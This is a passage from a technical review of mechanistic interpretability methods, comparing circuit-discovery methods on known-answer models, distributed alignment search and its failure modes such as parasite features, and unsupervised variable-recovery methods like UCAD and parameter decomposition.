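Node-level SP scored low partly because of how Gupta and colleagues scored it. The method selects components, and they counted an edge as selected if both its ends were. In the sorting network, which has 15 possible edges, a perfect selection keeps everything except MLP layer 2. Ten edges connect the parts it keeps, but the program needs only five of them, so the AUROC is 0.75 even though the components are all correct. Since a grouping method needs the right components first, node-level SP may be more useful for grouping than its ranking suggests.

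Every method except plain EAP beat ACDC on a model that checks whether each token's length is odd or even, and Gupta and colleagues left the reason for future work. They also ran ACDC on the compiled originals of these models, where its edge AUROC was at least as high as on the trained versions in all but five cases. The circuits therefore seem harder to find in the trained versions.

### Did small gradients defeat EAP?

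Plain EAP did worse than the same method with averaged gradients. Gupta and colleagues found very small gradients in the models, and they suggest this could explain why SP and plain EAP also did worse than ACDC, which measures the effect of each edge directly. They suggest the small gradients may come from the strict training, which continued until both intervention accuracies reached 100%.

As in the flat-curve example, this could happen when a network is almost certain of the right answer. The loss is nearly flat there, so a small change to an important edge has almost no effect, even though a full swap reverses the answer. EAP measures the slope only in this flat region, while EAP-IG also measures it closer to the full swap, where the curve is steep.

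However, AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so shrinking every gradient by the same factor would not change EAP's AUROC. Small gradients can lower it only if they shrink the scores of true edges more than those of false ones, or if they are so small that rounding errors change the order. Gupta and colleagues did not test either possibility.

Tan and colleagues later reran all five methods on 16 models, 15 of them from InterpBench, and plain EAP did well, with a median edge AUROC of 0.960 under one way of scoring. These models also came from strict training, so strict training alone can't be enough to make EAP perform poorly. The two groups tested partly different sets of models and used different procedures. In their main evaluation, Tan and colleagues used validation data to choose, for each method, whether to rank edges by their raw scores or by their absolute values. This choice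 could matter a lot for EAP, because an edge gets a negative score if corrupting it lowers the loss, and ranking by raw scores puts that edge at the bottom however large its effect is.

### Learning from circuits that are already known

The methods so far all start from scratch on each model. Tan and colleagues asked whether a method could instead learn from models with known circuits how to recognise circuits in new models. Their method, Graph Circuit Learning (GCL), uses a graph neural network, which updates its description of each part of a graph using the descriptions of neighbouring parts, a process called message passing.

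For each edge, the network receives six vectors. Two are the activations of the component where the edge starts, on the original and corrupted inputs, and two are the edge's contributions to the next component on those inputs. The last two are the gradient at the next component and that gradient translated back to the start of the edge. In the selected version, consecutive edges exchange messages, and the network then estimates the probability that each edge belongs to the circuit.

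Message passing is meant to help with interactions between edges that separate scores can't capture. Suppose two edges carry the same bit, and the next component outputs 1 if either bit is 1. When both bits are 1, corrupting one edge changes nothing, but corrupting both changes the answer. Each edge's importance depends on the other, so a method that scores them one by one from the intact model may reject both.

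Tan and colleagues used 25 models for training and cross-validation and held out 16 for the final test. To keep near-copies of training models out of the test, they kept models with, for example, matching program templates or the same circuit on the same side of the split. The held-out models were often larger, with up to 1,520 edges, compared with at most 262 in the training pool.

On the held-out models, GCL reached a median edge AUROC of 0.946. Scores varied widely between models, with the middle half running from 0.841 to 0.980. Without message passing, the median fell to 0.926. This drop is not much larger than the variation between random seeds, which was about 0.014 for each median, and it shows that the six vectors alone contain most of the useful information about an edge.

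They also adapted PGExplainer, which explains the predictions of graph neural networks. Their version trains a small network that uses a transformer's weights to score its edges, so that the transformer keeps its output when the low-scoring edges are corrupted. This training needs no known circuits, but it must be repeated for each model. The adapted method's median was 0.950, slightly above GCL's.

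Tan and colleagues call these results preliminary, limit their conclusions to semi-synthetic models, and don't claim that GCL is the strongest method. EAP-IG had a higher median than either of their methods in the same evaluation. Learning from labelled circuits also has its own risk. All of GCL's training models came from Tracr programs through the same strict training, so GCL may have learned where this procedure tends to put circuits, which wouldn't help on a model made another way.

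### High scores and missing edges

The ranking of the methods depends on how the evaluator draws the ROC curve. In their main evaluation, Tan and colleagues followed MIB, a benchmark for interpretability methods, and scored circuits at ten fixed sizes. When they repeated the comparison using every available threshold, ACDC moved to first place and the adapted PGExplainer fell from 0.950 to 0.887. Cross-validation also picked a different version of GCL under this scoring. Message passing mattered more for that version, and the median was 0.945 with it and 0.858 without it.

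A more practical test is to ask each method for a circuit no larger than the true one. Precision is the share of selected edges that belong to the true circuit, and recall is the share of the true circuit's edges that the method selected. The table gives medians over the 16 held-out models, next to the AUROC computed across all thresholds.

| Method | Edge AUROC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
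| ACDC | 0.979 | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| EAP-IG | 0.975 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| EAP | 0.960 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| GCL | 0.945 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Adapted PGExplainer | 0.887 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Edge-level SP | 0.855 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Node-level SP | 0.848 | 0.50 | 0.36 |

(The precision and recall for GCL belong to the version with an AUROC of 0.946 in the main evaluation.)

Even the methods with nearly perfect AUROC missed about four in ten true edges. This is possible because the median circuit contains only 5.7% of a model's edges.

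Some of the missing edges may not be real failures, because not every component labelled as part of a circuit affects the output. A method can also miss an edge without missing a component, because the component can stay in the circuit through its other edges. Still, anyone grouping the parts of a circuit would start from a list with many errors, even on models far smaller and simpler than a language model.

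Allowing a method to return more edges helps it find more of the true ones but lowers its precision. When circuits could keep 10% of a model's edges, ACDC's median recall rose to 0.98 and its precision fell to 0.34. This may be better for grouping, because a later step can test the extra parts and discard those that do nothing, but it can't group a part that the circuit left out.

When the true circuit is unknown, researchers usually judge a method by how well its circuits reproduce the model's behaviour. The methods rank differently again on this measure. Edge-level SP and GCL were about equally good at finding the known edges, with average precision of 0.51 and 0.49, but SP's circuits preserved behaviour much better. Tan and colleagues measured the shortfall from perfect preservation across the ten circuit sizes as 0.047 for SP and 0.179 for GCL. SP does well on this test because it trains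 its masks to preserve the model's output, which it can do with edges that the planted algorithm doesn't use.

### What a perfect circuit would leave open

Even if a method found exactly the five edges that the sorting program needs, the discovered circuit would not show where one variable ends and another begins. The edge from attention layer 1 to MLP layer 1 lies inside the group that computes `target_pos`, and the edge from MLP layer 1 to attention layer 2 connects that group to the next one, but the circuit does not distinguish between these two kinds of edge.

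The scoring also merges the inputs that determine where an attention head attends with those that determine what it copies, so it doesn't show what each connection is for. In the sorting network, attention layer 2 receives the counts from MLP layer 1 and the numbers from the input. A circuit with merged edges contains both connections but doesn't show that the counts determine where the numbers go.

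The circuit also doesn't identify the function. Many InterpBench programs share a circuit, so a method could score a perfect 1 on two of them without distinguishing one from the other.

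## Given the algorithm, can a method find where its variables are stored?

An alignment search starts with an algorithm that the researcher supplies and looks for the parts or directions of the network that behave like the algorithm's variables. Méloux and colleagues call this strategy "what-then-where" in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. It can find the boundary between two variables when a circuit doesn't determine it, but only if someone has already thought of the variables.

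### Learning a rotation

Early searches tried groups of neurons one after another. A layer of 32 neurons has about 600 million groups of 16, and this kind of search misses any variable stored along a direction rather than in a group of neurons. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) proposed distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns the directions by gradient descent.

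They explain the idea with another hand-built network for logical AND, with inputs coded as 1 and 0 as before. Its hidden units are

$$h_1 = 0.94\,x_1 - 0.34\,x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.34\,x_1 + 0.94\,x_2,$$

which is the input rotated by 20 degrees. The network outputs "true" if $h_1 + h_2$ is greater than 1.8, and this gives the right answer on all four inputs.

Suppose we align $x_1$ with $h_1$. With base (0, 1) and source (1, 1), the algorithm combines a 1 from the source with a 1 from the base and outputs "true". The network takes 0.60 for $h_1$ from the source and keeps 0.94 for $h_2$ from the base, and their sum of 1.54 is too small for "true". If we first rotate the hidden layer back by 20 degrees, the two new coordinates are exactly $x_1$ and $x_2$. Swapping the first coordinate and then restoring the rotation gives 0.60 and 1.28, which is enough for "true", and every other swap also works.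 The wrong alignment is hard to spot from its score because it fails on only one of the 16 pairs of base and source, which gives it an IIA of 94%.

DAS searches for such a rotation in a network where nobody knows it.

1. Freeze the network. Choose the algorithm, the layer to search, and the number of dimensions $k$ for each variable.
2. Start with an orthogonal matrix $R$, which turns the layer's activity $h$ into coordinates $Rh$ along new perpendicular axes. Assign $k$ of these coordinates to each variable and leave any others unassigned.
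3. Run the network on a base and a source input. Replace one variable's coordinates in the base run with those from the source run, undo the rotation, and let the later layers finish.
4. Run the algorithm with the matching swap, and adjust $R$ so that the network's output comes closer to the algorithm's.
5. When training ends, measure IIA.

If $P_V$ keeps only the coordinates assigned to variable $V$ and $P_0$ keeps only the rest, the activity after the swap in step 3 is

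$$h' = R^{-1}\big(P_0 R\,h_{\text{base}} + P_V R\,h_{\text{source}}\big).$$

Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses the same loss as interchange intervention training (IIT), but it trains the alignment on a fixed network instead of training the network to fit a fixed alignment. Geiger and colleagues estimate that trying all 600 million groups of neurons would take about 600 million seconds, or 19 years, whereas DAS took 502 seconds.

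In DAS, the researcher still has to choose $k$. Boundless DAS, introduced in *Interpretability at Scale*, instead learns $k$ by giving each rotated dimension a weight between 0 and 1 and training the weights along with the rotation.

### A network that compares two comparisons

Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on a task called hierarchical equality. The input is four objects, $w$, $x$, $y$ and $z$, each a random vector. The answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does, that is, if $(w = x) = (y = z)$. So A, A, B, B and A, B, C, D are true, and A, B, C, C is false. They trained a three-layer feed-forward network until it made no mistakes, even on objects it had not seen.

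They then gave DAS three algorithms that each solve the task. The first computes both equalities and compares them. The second computes only the left equality, $w = x$, as a separate step. The third stores the identity of the first object and leaves everything else to the final step. The table gives the IIA for a network with 16 neurons per layer and 8 dimensions per variable, next to the best layer 1 result from a limited brute-force search over neurons.

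| Algorithm | DAS, layer 1 | DAS, layer 2 | DAS, layer 3 | Brute force, layer 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both equalities | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Left equality only | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| Identity of first object | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

These scores are the best of three runs, measured on the swaps that DAS trained on. A score of 0.50 is about chance, because the two answers are equally common. The second algorithm describes part of what the first does, so the two are not really alternatives. The third is a proper control because it also solves the task, but DAS found nothing that behaves like its variable.

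The scores for the later layers are harder to interpret. DAS can represent every alignment that the brute-force search tries, but in layer 3 brute force reached 0.57 for the left equality and DAS never got above 0.50. DAS can therefore miss an alignment that exists, so a low IIA doesn't prove that a variable is absent.

A high IIA also doesn't prove that the network has already computed the variable. Geiger and colleagues tested this by training a second rotation inside the subspace that DAS had found. When they looked for the identity of the first object in the left-equality subspace, the IIA was 0.51, so the subspace seems to hold the relation and not the objects. They ran the same test on a BERT model that predicts whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ in a single word. DAS found a subspace in layer 9 with an IIA of 1.00 for whether one word entails the other, as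 "dog" entails "mammal". But the second rotation found word identity inside that subspace, with an IIA of up to 0.98. The subspace therefore held the two words, and BERT could still compute the relation between them later.

As another control, Geiger and colleagues ran DAS on random networks that performed at chance. IIA did not rise in small networks, but it did when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude wider than the 16-dimensional input. They conclude that DAS can't construct entirely new behaviour from random structure, though the rise in wide networks suggests that it can partly do so.

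### When an algorithm fits only some inputs

If 70% of swaps succeed, the algorithm may be mostly right or completely misleading. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) show how this problem arises even in simple addition. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small to add three numbers $X$, $Y$ and $Z$ from 1 to 10, and used DAS to look for each number, the sum of each pair, and the full total.

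In the first four layers, DAS could find each number separately. By layer 11, it could find only the total. In between, $X + Y$ and $Z$ fitted better than the other candidates, perhaps because GPT-2 processes text from left to right and has no access to $Z$ when it processes $Y$. But neither fitted on all inputs. The total had a perfect IIA in every layer, but this isn't evidence of how the model adds, because a large enough subspace can hold whatever determines the answer.

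Their remedy is to let different algorithms describe different inputs. For example, a combined hypothesis might be that the model adds $X$ and $Y$ first when $X$ is small, and $Y$ and $Z$ first when $X$ is larger. To divide the inputs, they test every pair in both directions and record the share of swaps that succeed under each algorithm. For each algorithm, a greedy procedure then collects the largest set of inputs it can find whose average success rate stays above a chosen threshold. The procedure keeps the algorithm with the largest set, removes those inputs, and repeats. Any remaining inputs go to the trivial algorithm, which has no intermediate steps.

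Pîslar and colleagues measure a hypothesis's strength by the share of inputs it assigns a non-trivial algorithm, and its faithfulness by IIA. A researcher can increase one by giving up some of the other. This trade-off was clearest on a logic task with 64 inputs, such as "not (not X and Y)". When every swap had to succeed, single algorithms covered at most about half of the inputs, while one combination covered 75% and another 88%. When the required IIA was only 0.8, each single algorithm covered all the inputs, so that threshold doesn't distinguish the candidates on this task.

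Part of the gain may come from selection, because the procedure chooses the sets of inputs using the same swaps it then counts as successes. It would probably find some favourable sets even if the network did not switch between algorithms. A network built to use one algorithm on some inputs and another on the rest would show how large this effect is.

### What a flexible enough map can find

DAS assumes that each variable lies along straight directions. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this, and there is evidence that networks store some quantities in curved arrangements. Geiger and colleagues therefore suggested that an invertible non-linear map might suit such cases better.

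Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can be any invertible function, every algorithm for a task fits every network that solves it. The theorem needs five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Each layer keeps enough information to identify the input.
- In each layer, some pattern of activity leads to each possible output.
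- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, this is because a swap usually creates a combination of coordinates that no ordinary input produces. Nothing constrains where the map sends this combination when it translates the coordinates back into the network's activity, so the map can send it to whatever activity gives the output the algorithm requires. The second assumption ensures that the coordinates can identify the inputs involved, and the third ensures that suitable activity exists. The map itself then implements the algorithm, much like a lookup table.

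Gradient descent can find such maps in practice. Sutter and colleagues repeated the hierarchical-equality experiment with reversible neural networks as maps. For the algorithms that compute equalities, IIA no longer dropped in the later layers and was near-perfect in all three. On a randomly initialised network, the most complex map still reached over 80%. The first-object algorithm stayed near 50% with every map, though further experiments suggested that this was because the maps were too small, not because the information was missing.

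They also studied Pythia language models on the name task from GPT-2 small. The algorithm's one variable records whether the second sentence repeats the first or the second of the two names. With the flexible map, IIA was 100% on randomly initialised models of every size they tried, from 31 to 410 million parameters. These models can't do the task, so the result goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network can do it.

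For the 410-million-parameter model, the IIA of linear maps rose during training along with the model's accuracy and came close to perfect only at the end, while the flexible eight-layer map was near-perfect throughout. Simpler non-linear maps also became sufficient as training went on, so how complex a map has to be may be more informative about a network than whether some map works. But Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much complexity is too much. Researchers had earlier raised the same question about probes, because a complex classifier may itself learn the variable, and they never settled it.

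### Parasite features

Restricting the search to linear maps doesn't fully solve the problem. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues describe how a linear map can connect two unrelated directions: a discriminative direction, along which inputs separate according to some property, and a steering direction, along which moving the activity changes the output. The map sets how far to push the activity along the steering direction based on its position along the discriminative one.

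The language model with an inert gender neuron, introduced earlier, shows how this works in numbers. Write the activity as $(g, n)$, where $g$ is the neuron, at −1 for a male subject and 1 for a female one, and $n$ is the direction that controls the verb, with "is" below zero and "are" above. If a linear map exposes a single coordinate to swap, the result is always

$$h' = h_{\text{base}} + \langle r,\, h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}} \rangle\, w,$$

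where the map reads the difference between source and base along $r$ and writes it along $w$. A rotation has to use the same direction for both. Halfway between the two axes, that direction is $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$.

Suppose "the man" gives $(-1, -0.5)$ and "the woman" gives $(1, -0.5)$. Both take "is". Swapping from "the woman" into "the man" adds $(1, 1)$ and produces $(0, 0.5)$, so the verb becomes "are". Swapping from another man changes nothing.

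The trick fails if the model stores number more strongly. With $n = -2$, the same rotation moves it only to −1, and the verb stays "is". But a general linear map can read along $(1, 0)$ and write along $(1, 2)$, which moves $n$ from −2 to 2. Sutter and colleagues prove that such a map exists whenever the two classes of input are far enough apart and tightly enough clustered compared with the distance to the point where the output changes. They prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions. The inert neuron is a thought experiment, and they don't report running DAS on such a network.

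They do report experiments on pretrained models. The maps they used apply a rotation and then a linear map to only two of the resulting coordinates, so they are barely more flexible than ordinary DAS. In Pythia-1B, these maps made the gender of the subject control whether the verb was singular or plural, on sentences kept out of training. Results for two other models show how strong the effect can be:

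| Model | Rotation, best layer | Rotation plus linear, best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 2.03 | 2.83 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.53 | 2.46 |

The scores are log-odds, so 2.83 means the swap multiplied the odds of the intended verb by about 17. For comparison, a genuine feature, whether the subject is singular or plural, scored 4.3 in Pythia-1B. In GPT-2 Medium, the plain rotation did as well as the more flexible map. Sutter and colleagues leave open whether the rotation had also found a parasite.

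The second experiment is more worrying because its variable is plausible, whereas no researcher would propose that gender controls the number of a verb. Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy, and an obvious algorithm for this has a variable for whether to carry a one. On "27 and 64", which requires a carry, swapping in "no carry" from "18 and 11" should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations can't find such a variable in this model, but the slightly more flexible map found something that passes the test.

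Three further checks suggest that the result is a parasite. First, Sutter and colleagues trained the map to change the answer by other amounts, from 1 to 9, and it succeeded at least 96.6% of the time. A carry would not change an answer by 3, so the map evidently requires only that the inputs be separated. Second, they moved the activity to many points in the two coordinates and found that the inputs separated along one diagonal, while the output changed along the other. For the genuine number feature, by contrast, the inputs already lay in the regions that produced their own outputs. Third, removing both dimensions lowered accuracy on addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.12% after removing random pairs of dimensions. This check is weaker because models can sometimes compensate for missing parts. Llama may still have a carry variable, perhaps stored non-linearly.

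### Is using an ignored direction always a mistake?

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2023) had earlier described a narrower version of the same problem, an "interpretability illusion" that can arise when researchers swap activity along chosen directions. The illusion involves two directions. One separates the inputs, but the later layers don't use it. The other could change the output but is dormant, meaning that it doesn't vary on ordinary inputs. A swap along a direction between the two activates the dormant one, which changes the output. The paper showed that this can also happen in subspaces of several dimensions, and demonstrated the illusion on the name task.

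Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that using an ignored direction doesn't by itself make an explanation false. In Sutter and colleagues' summary, the argument is that the direction in which earlier layers write a variable need not be perpendicular to the directions that later layers ignore. For example, an earlier layer might write a variable equally into two neurons, and the next layer might read only one of them. The variable's true location is then the direction that weights both neurons equally, even though half of it has no effect. Geiger also co-wrote the original paper.

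The reply seems right about this case, but the two neurons differ from Makelov and colleagues' example in a testable way. The neuron that the next layer reads varies with the variable on ordinary inputs, while a dormant direction does not. So it helps to check whether the swapped activity resembles anything the network produces naturally. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) studies swaps that push a network into unnatural states, and separates harmless cases from harmful ones. It uses a version of DAS that reserves a separate subspace for activity with no effect on behaviour.

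This check can miss parasite features, because their steering direction may be one that the model uses all the time, such as the one for number agreement. After the swap, the activity may look just like that of an ordinary sentence with a plural subject, and only the supposed connection to gender is false.

### Which checks hold up, and what a known algorithm adds

Using only rotations rules out the worst cases, but a rotation can still find a parasite under some conditions, and it misses variables that the network stores non-linearly. Testing on new examples of the same kind can catch a map that has memorised its training pairs, but not one that has learned a false connection that holds across the whole task. The 100% on random Pythia models came from held-out examples, and the false gender rule also worked on held-out sentences.

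Control algorithms are more informative. If a map can make the carry change an answer by 3 as easily as by 10, success with 10 is little evidence. But the false algorithm used as a control must be as easy to fit as the true one. The first-object algorithm failed even with flexible maps, but those maps were probably too small for it, so its failure doesn't show that they were safe to use for the equalities.

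A tester could use a known-algorithm model to measure how often each of these checks is right. In the compiled sorting network, an alignment with perfect IIA exists for `target_pos`, so if DAS is given the true algorithm and scores lower, its search has failed. In a compressed Tracr model whose layers still match the original, the tester can also compare the direction DAS returns with the true one. The unused heads in the networks from strict training should carry none of the algorithm's variables, so any that DAS finds there are false alarms. The tester could then count how many false alarms a limit on the map, a control algorithm or an ablation removes, and how many true variables each rejects.

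The experiments described here don't test this. They use networks trained only on a task, pretrained language models and random networks. The AND network and the gender neuron have known answers, but they are illustrations, with no reported search for those answers. The random networks come closest to a calibration. They contain no learned algorithm, so they can reveal false alarms but not missed variables.

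A false-alarm rate measured on a small model with a known algorithm would probably underestimate the rate for a large language model. Geiger and colleagues found that DAS had more success with wider random networks, and a wide model also has more pairs of unrelated directions for a map to connect. Testers could measure part of this effect by planting the same algorithm in networks of increasing width and adding directions that separate the inputs but affect nothing, as in the gender neuron example.

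## Without being given the algorithm, can a method recover its variables?

An alignment search needs a guess at the network's algorithm. When nobody can make one, a method has to work out the variables from the network's weights and activity alone. Researchers have tried clustering neurons, factoring the connections between parts, splitting up the weights, and learning dictionaries of features. Most of their tests with known answers use small synthetic systems that aren't transformers.

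### Clustering neurons by their connections

The oldest approach treats a network as a graph of neurons and looks for groups with strong connections inside and weak connections to the rest. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) measures this with the normalised cut, or n-cut. For groups $G_1, \dots, G_k$,

$$\text{n-cut} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{\text{cut}(G_i)}{\text{vol}(G_i)},$$

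where $\text{cut}(G_i)$ is the total strength of the edges that leave the group and $\text{vol}(G_i)$ adds up the strengths of all edges at each of its nodes. A low n-cut means well-separated groups. Spectral clustering finds a grouping with a low n-cut by solving an easier version of the problem. It uses eigenvectors of a matrix built from the edges to place each neuron at a point in space, and then groups nearby points.

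*Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021) applied this method to image classifiers and found that trained networks were often more clusterable than randomly initialised ones. But nobody knows the correct groups in an image classifier, so the finding doesn't show that a cluster carries out a step of an algorithm.

The compiled sorting network shows why it might not. Suppose we give each of the five edges that the program needs a strength of 1, and split the input, the output and the three working layers into two groups. There are 15 ways to do this, and three of them tie for the lowest n-cut:

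| First group | Second group | n-cut |
|---|---|---|
| Attention 1, MLP 1 | Input, attention 2, output | 0.83 |
| Input, attention 1 | MLP 1, attention 2, output | 0.83 |
| Input, attention 1, MLP 1 | Attention 2, output | 0.83 |

Only the first split isolates the two layers that produce `target_pos`, the position where each number should go. Using the real weights would probably break the tie, but the preferred split would then depend on the size of the weights, which a compiler can scale for reasons unrelated to the program's variables.

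### Factoring connections through a few variables

Saulus and colleagues look for a different kind of structure with their method, unsupervised causal abstraction discovery (UCAD). They assume that the low-level parts of a system affect one another only through a small number of hidden variables, and they try to recover those variables.

Let $A_{ij} = 1$ if part $i$ directly affects part $j$, $Q_{ik} = 1$ if part $i$ feeds variable $k$, and $R_{jk} = 1$ if variable $k$ feeds part $j$. Then part $i$ affects part $j$ whenever at least one variable connects them:

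$$A = Q \diamond R^{\top}, \qquad A_{ij} = \bigvee_{k} \big(Q_{ik} \wedge R_{jk}\big).$$

This is matrix multiplication with "and" in place of multiplication and "or" in place of addition. As an example, take three early parts (the rows of $A$), three later parts (its columns) and two variables:

$$\begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{bmatrix} \diamond \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 & 1 \end{bmatrix}.$$

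The third early part feeds both variables, so the groups can overlap.

To discover the variables, we have to recover the two matrices on the right from the one on the left. The first early part feeds only the first variable, so its row in $A$ shows exactly which later parts that variable affects. Likewise, the second early part feeds only the second variable, and its row shows which later parts that variable affects. Saulus and colleagues call an early part that feeds only one variable an in-anchor. An out-anchor is a later part that only one variable feeds, and its column shows which early parts feed that variable. Here the first two later parts are out-anchors.

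We don't need to know in advance which parts are anchors. The third early part's row contains all the 1s of the first row and more, so that part can't be an in-anchor. Saulus and colleagues prove that the in-anchors are exactly the parts whose nonzero rows contain no smaller nonzero row, and that the same holds for out-anchors and columns. If every variable has at least one anchor of each kind, there is only one way to factor $A$, apart from the numbering of the variables.

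Without anchors, the answer can be ambiguous. Saulus and colleagues give this matrix as one that no factoring with anchors can produce:

$$\begin{bmatrix} 0 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 0 \end{bmatrix}.$$

Three variables could produce the matrix in two ways. Each variable could take input from one early part and feed two later parts, or take input from two early parts and feed one later part. The first version has no out-anchors, the second has no in-anchors, and the matrix fits both equally well.

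The compiled sorting network has the same problem if we treat whole components as the parts. We can describe the two inputs of attention layer 2, the counts and the numbers, with one variable each or with a single combined variable. Either way, the network's five edges require four variables, and at least one of them lacks an anchor. UCAD also groups parts that act side by side through a shared variable, but attention layer 1 and MLP layer 1 act one after the other. To be useful on a compiled transformer, UCAD would probably have to work on smaller parts, such as neurons or single dimensions of the residual stream.

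### What UCAD recovers

In practice, UCAD has to learn $A$ from recorded activity. For each pair of a part and a variable, it learns whether the part feeds the variable, the variable feeds the part, or neither. At the same time, it learns functions that compute the variables from the parts and predict the parts from the variables. Training maximises the accuracy of these predictions, subject to constraints that rule out loops, require anchors and limit the number of connections.

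Saulus and colleagues first tested UCAD on randomly generated systems of 16 to 128 parts with 3 to 8 hidden variables. In the 13 settings where at least one of the two kinds of function was linear, the average correlation between recovered and true variables was 0.83. The table shows four of the settings in which the parts determine the variables non-linearly, with baseline scores for randomly rotated variables.

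| System | Recovered variables | True ones rotated | Recovered ones rotated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 parts in layers, no noise | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| 16 parts in layers, no noise | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| 64 parts without layers, noise | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| 16 parts without layers, no noise | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.62 |

UCAD clearly separated the variables in the first system but hardly did so in the last. Results from the simplest systems suggest why. With 16 parts, linear functions and no noise, UCAD captured all the information, since a linear combination of the recovered variables could reproduce each true variable perfectly. But it still partly mixed the variables together, and the average correlation between recovered and true variables was only about 0.88.

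When both kinds of function were non-linear, the correlation fell to 0.63, no better than rotated variables scored in the other settings. Some fall was to be expected, because the theory then allows UCAD to return any one-to-one recoding of a variable. A score that also detects curved relationships was higher, at 0.70 for 16 parts and 0.79 for 64. However, small neural networks trained to predict the true variables from the recovered ones explained only 65% and 68% of the variance. Recoding shouldn't lower that figure, so it can't explain the whole fall. Saulus and colleagues say they need experiments on more graphs to understand the discrepancy.

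These tests favour UCAD because every generated system had anchors and the method was given the number of variables to look for. How well it works when either condition fails is unknown.

### Divisibility by six

Saulus and colleagues also applied UCAD to five multilayer perceptrons, each with three hidden layers of 32 neurons, that they had trained to decide whether a number below one million is divisible by 6. A person would check whether the last digit is even and whether the sum of the digits is divisible by 3. UCAD received the activity of the 96 hidden neurons, including activity from runs in which the researchers replaced one neuron's value, and learned three variables.

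The table shows how well the best-matching learned variable tracked each quantity, averaged over the five networks. The second score also detects curved relationships.

| Quantity | Correlation | Second score |
|---|---|---|
| Divisible by 2 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Divisible by 6 | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| Divisible by 3 | 0.06 | 0.32 |
| Sum of the digits | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| Divisible by 5 (control) | 0.06 | 0.14 |

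Only divisibility by 2 stands out. The correlation of 0.37 for divisibility by 6 is weak evidence of a separate variable. Divisibility by 2 and divisibility by 6 are correlated at 0.45, so a variable that tracks the first at 0.80 would correlate with the second at about 0.36 anyway. The second score of 0.55 is higher than this overlap can explain, so the learned variables probably also contain some information about divisibility by 3. The sum of the digits did hardly better than the control.

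The networks were almost perfectly accurate, so they must have distinguished multiples of 3 somehow. Saulus and colleagues point out that they may have learned a shortcut that works only for numbers below a million. We can't tell whether UCAD missed the variable or the networks never had it. Testing UCAD on a network with a planted algorithm would settle this.

### Splitting up the weights

Some researchers instead divide the weights themselves, so that a single neuron or attention head can take part in several mechanisms. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), which writes all of a network's weights $\theta$ as a sum of components of the same size:

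$$\theta = P_1 + P_2 + \dots + P_C.$$

(These parameter components are patterns of weights, whereas elsewhere "component" means a head or an MLP layer.) Training pushes the components towards three properties: they should add up to the original weights, each input should need as few of them as possible, and each should be simple, meaning it involves few layers and few directions. For each batch of inputs, APD uses gradients to estimate which components matter most, keeps a fixed number of these, and trains them to reproduce the network's output.

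Braun and colleagues tested this on small networks whose mechanisms they could work out. The first compresses five input features into two dimensions and then reconstructs them:

$$\hat{x} = \text{ReLU}(W^{\top} W x + b),$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Few features are present at once. If only the third feature is present, the network uses only the third column of $W$ to encode it, so Braun and colleagues take the five columns to be the true mechanisms. Standard matrix factorisations such as singular value decomposition could not find them, because they return at most two pieces for a matrix with two rows.

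APD found the directions of the columns almost perfectly but made them about 10% too short. It was also sensitive to its settings, especially the number of components to keep, which nobody would know in advance for a real network. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) introduced SPD to address both problems. The table compares the two methods on this network and a larger one. The cosine similarity between recovered and true columns and the ratio of their lengths should both be 1.

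| Network | APD: cosine | APD: length | SPD: cosine | SPD: length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features, 2 dimensions | 0.998 | 0.893 | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| 40 features, 10 dimensions | 0.996 | 0.935 | 1.000 | 1.010 |

SPD splits each weight matrix into subcomponents, which are matrices of rank one. For each input, it predicts an importance $g$ between 0 and 1 for every subcomponent and then multiplies the subcomponent by

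$$m = g + (1 - g)\,r,$$

where $r$ is a random number between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with $g = 1$ stays intact, while one with $g = 0$ can shrink by any amount. The network's output has to survive this, and a penalty keeps the importances low, so SPD learns to give high importance only to subcomponents that the input really needs.

SPD is also less likely to split a mechanism into ever finer parts, because the pieces must still add up to the original weights. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this by inserting a 2×2 identity matrix into the middle of the small network. SPD correctly returned five subcomponents for the features and two for the inserted matrix, while APD failed on this network.

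### When researchers disagree about the true mechanisms

The next test network computes $x + \text{ReLU}(x)$ for each of 100 inputs but has only 50 neurons, so every neuron must contribute to several functions. APD found components that each carry out one of the 100 functions, though some also contained part of a second function. It could also find mechanisms that span two MLP layers, but it mixed functions together more often there.

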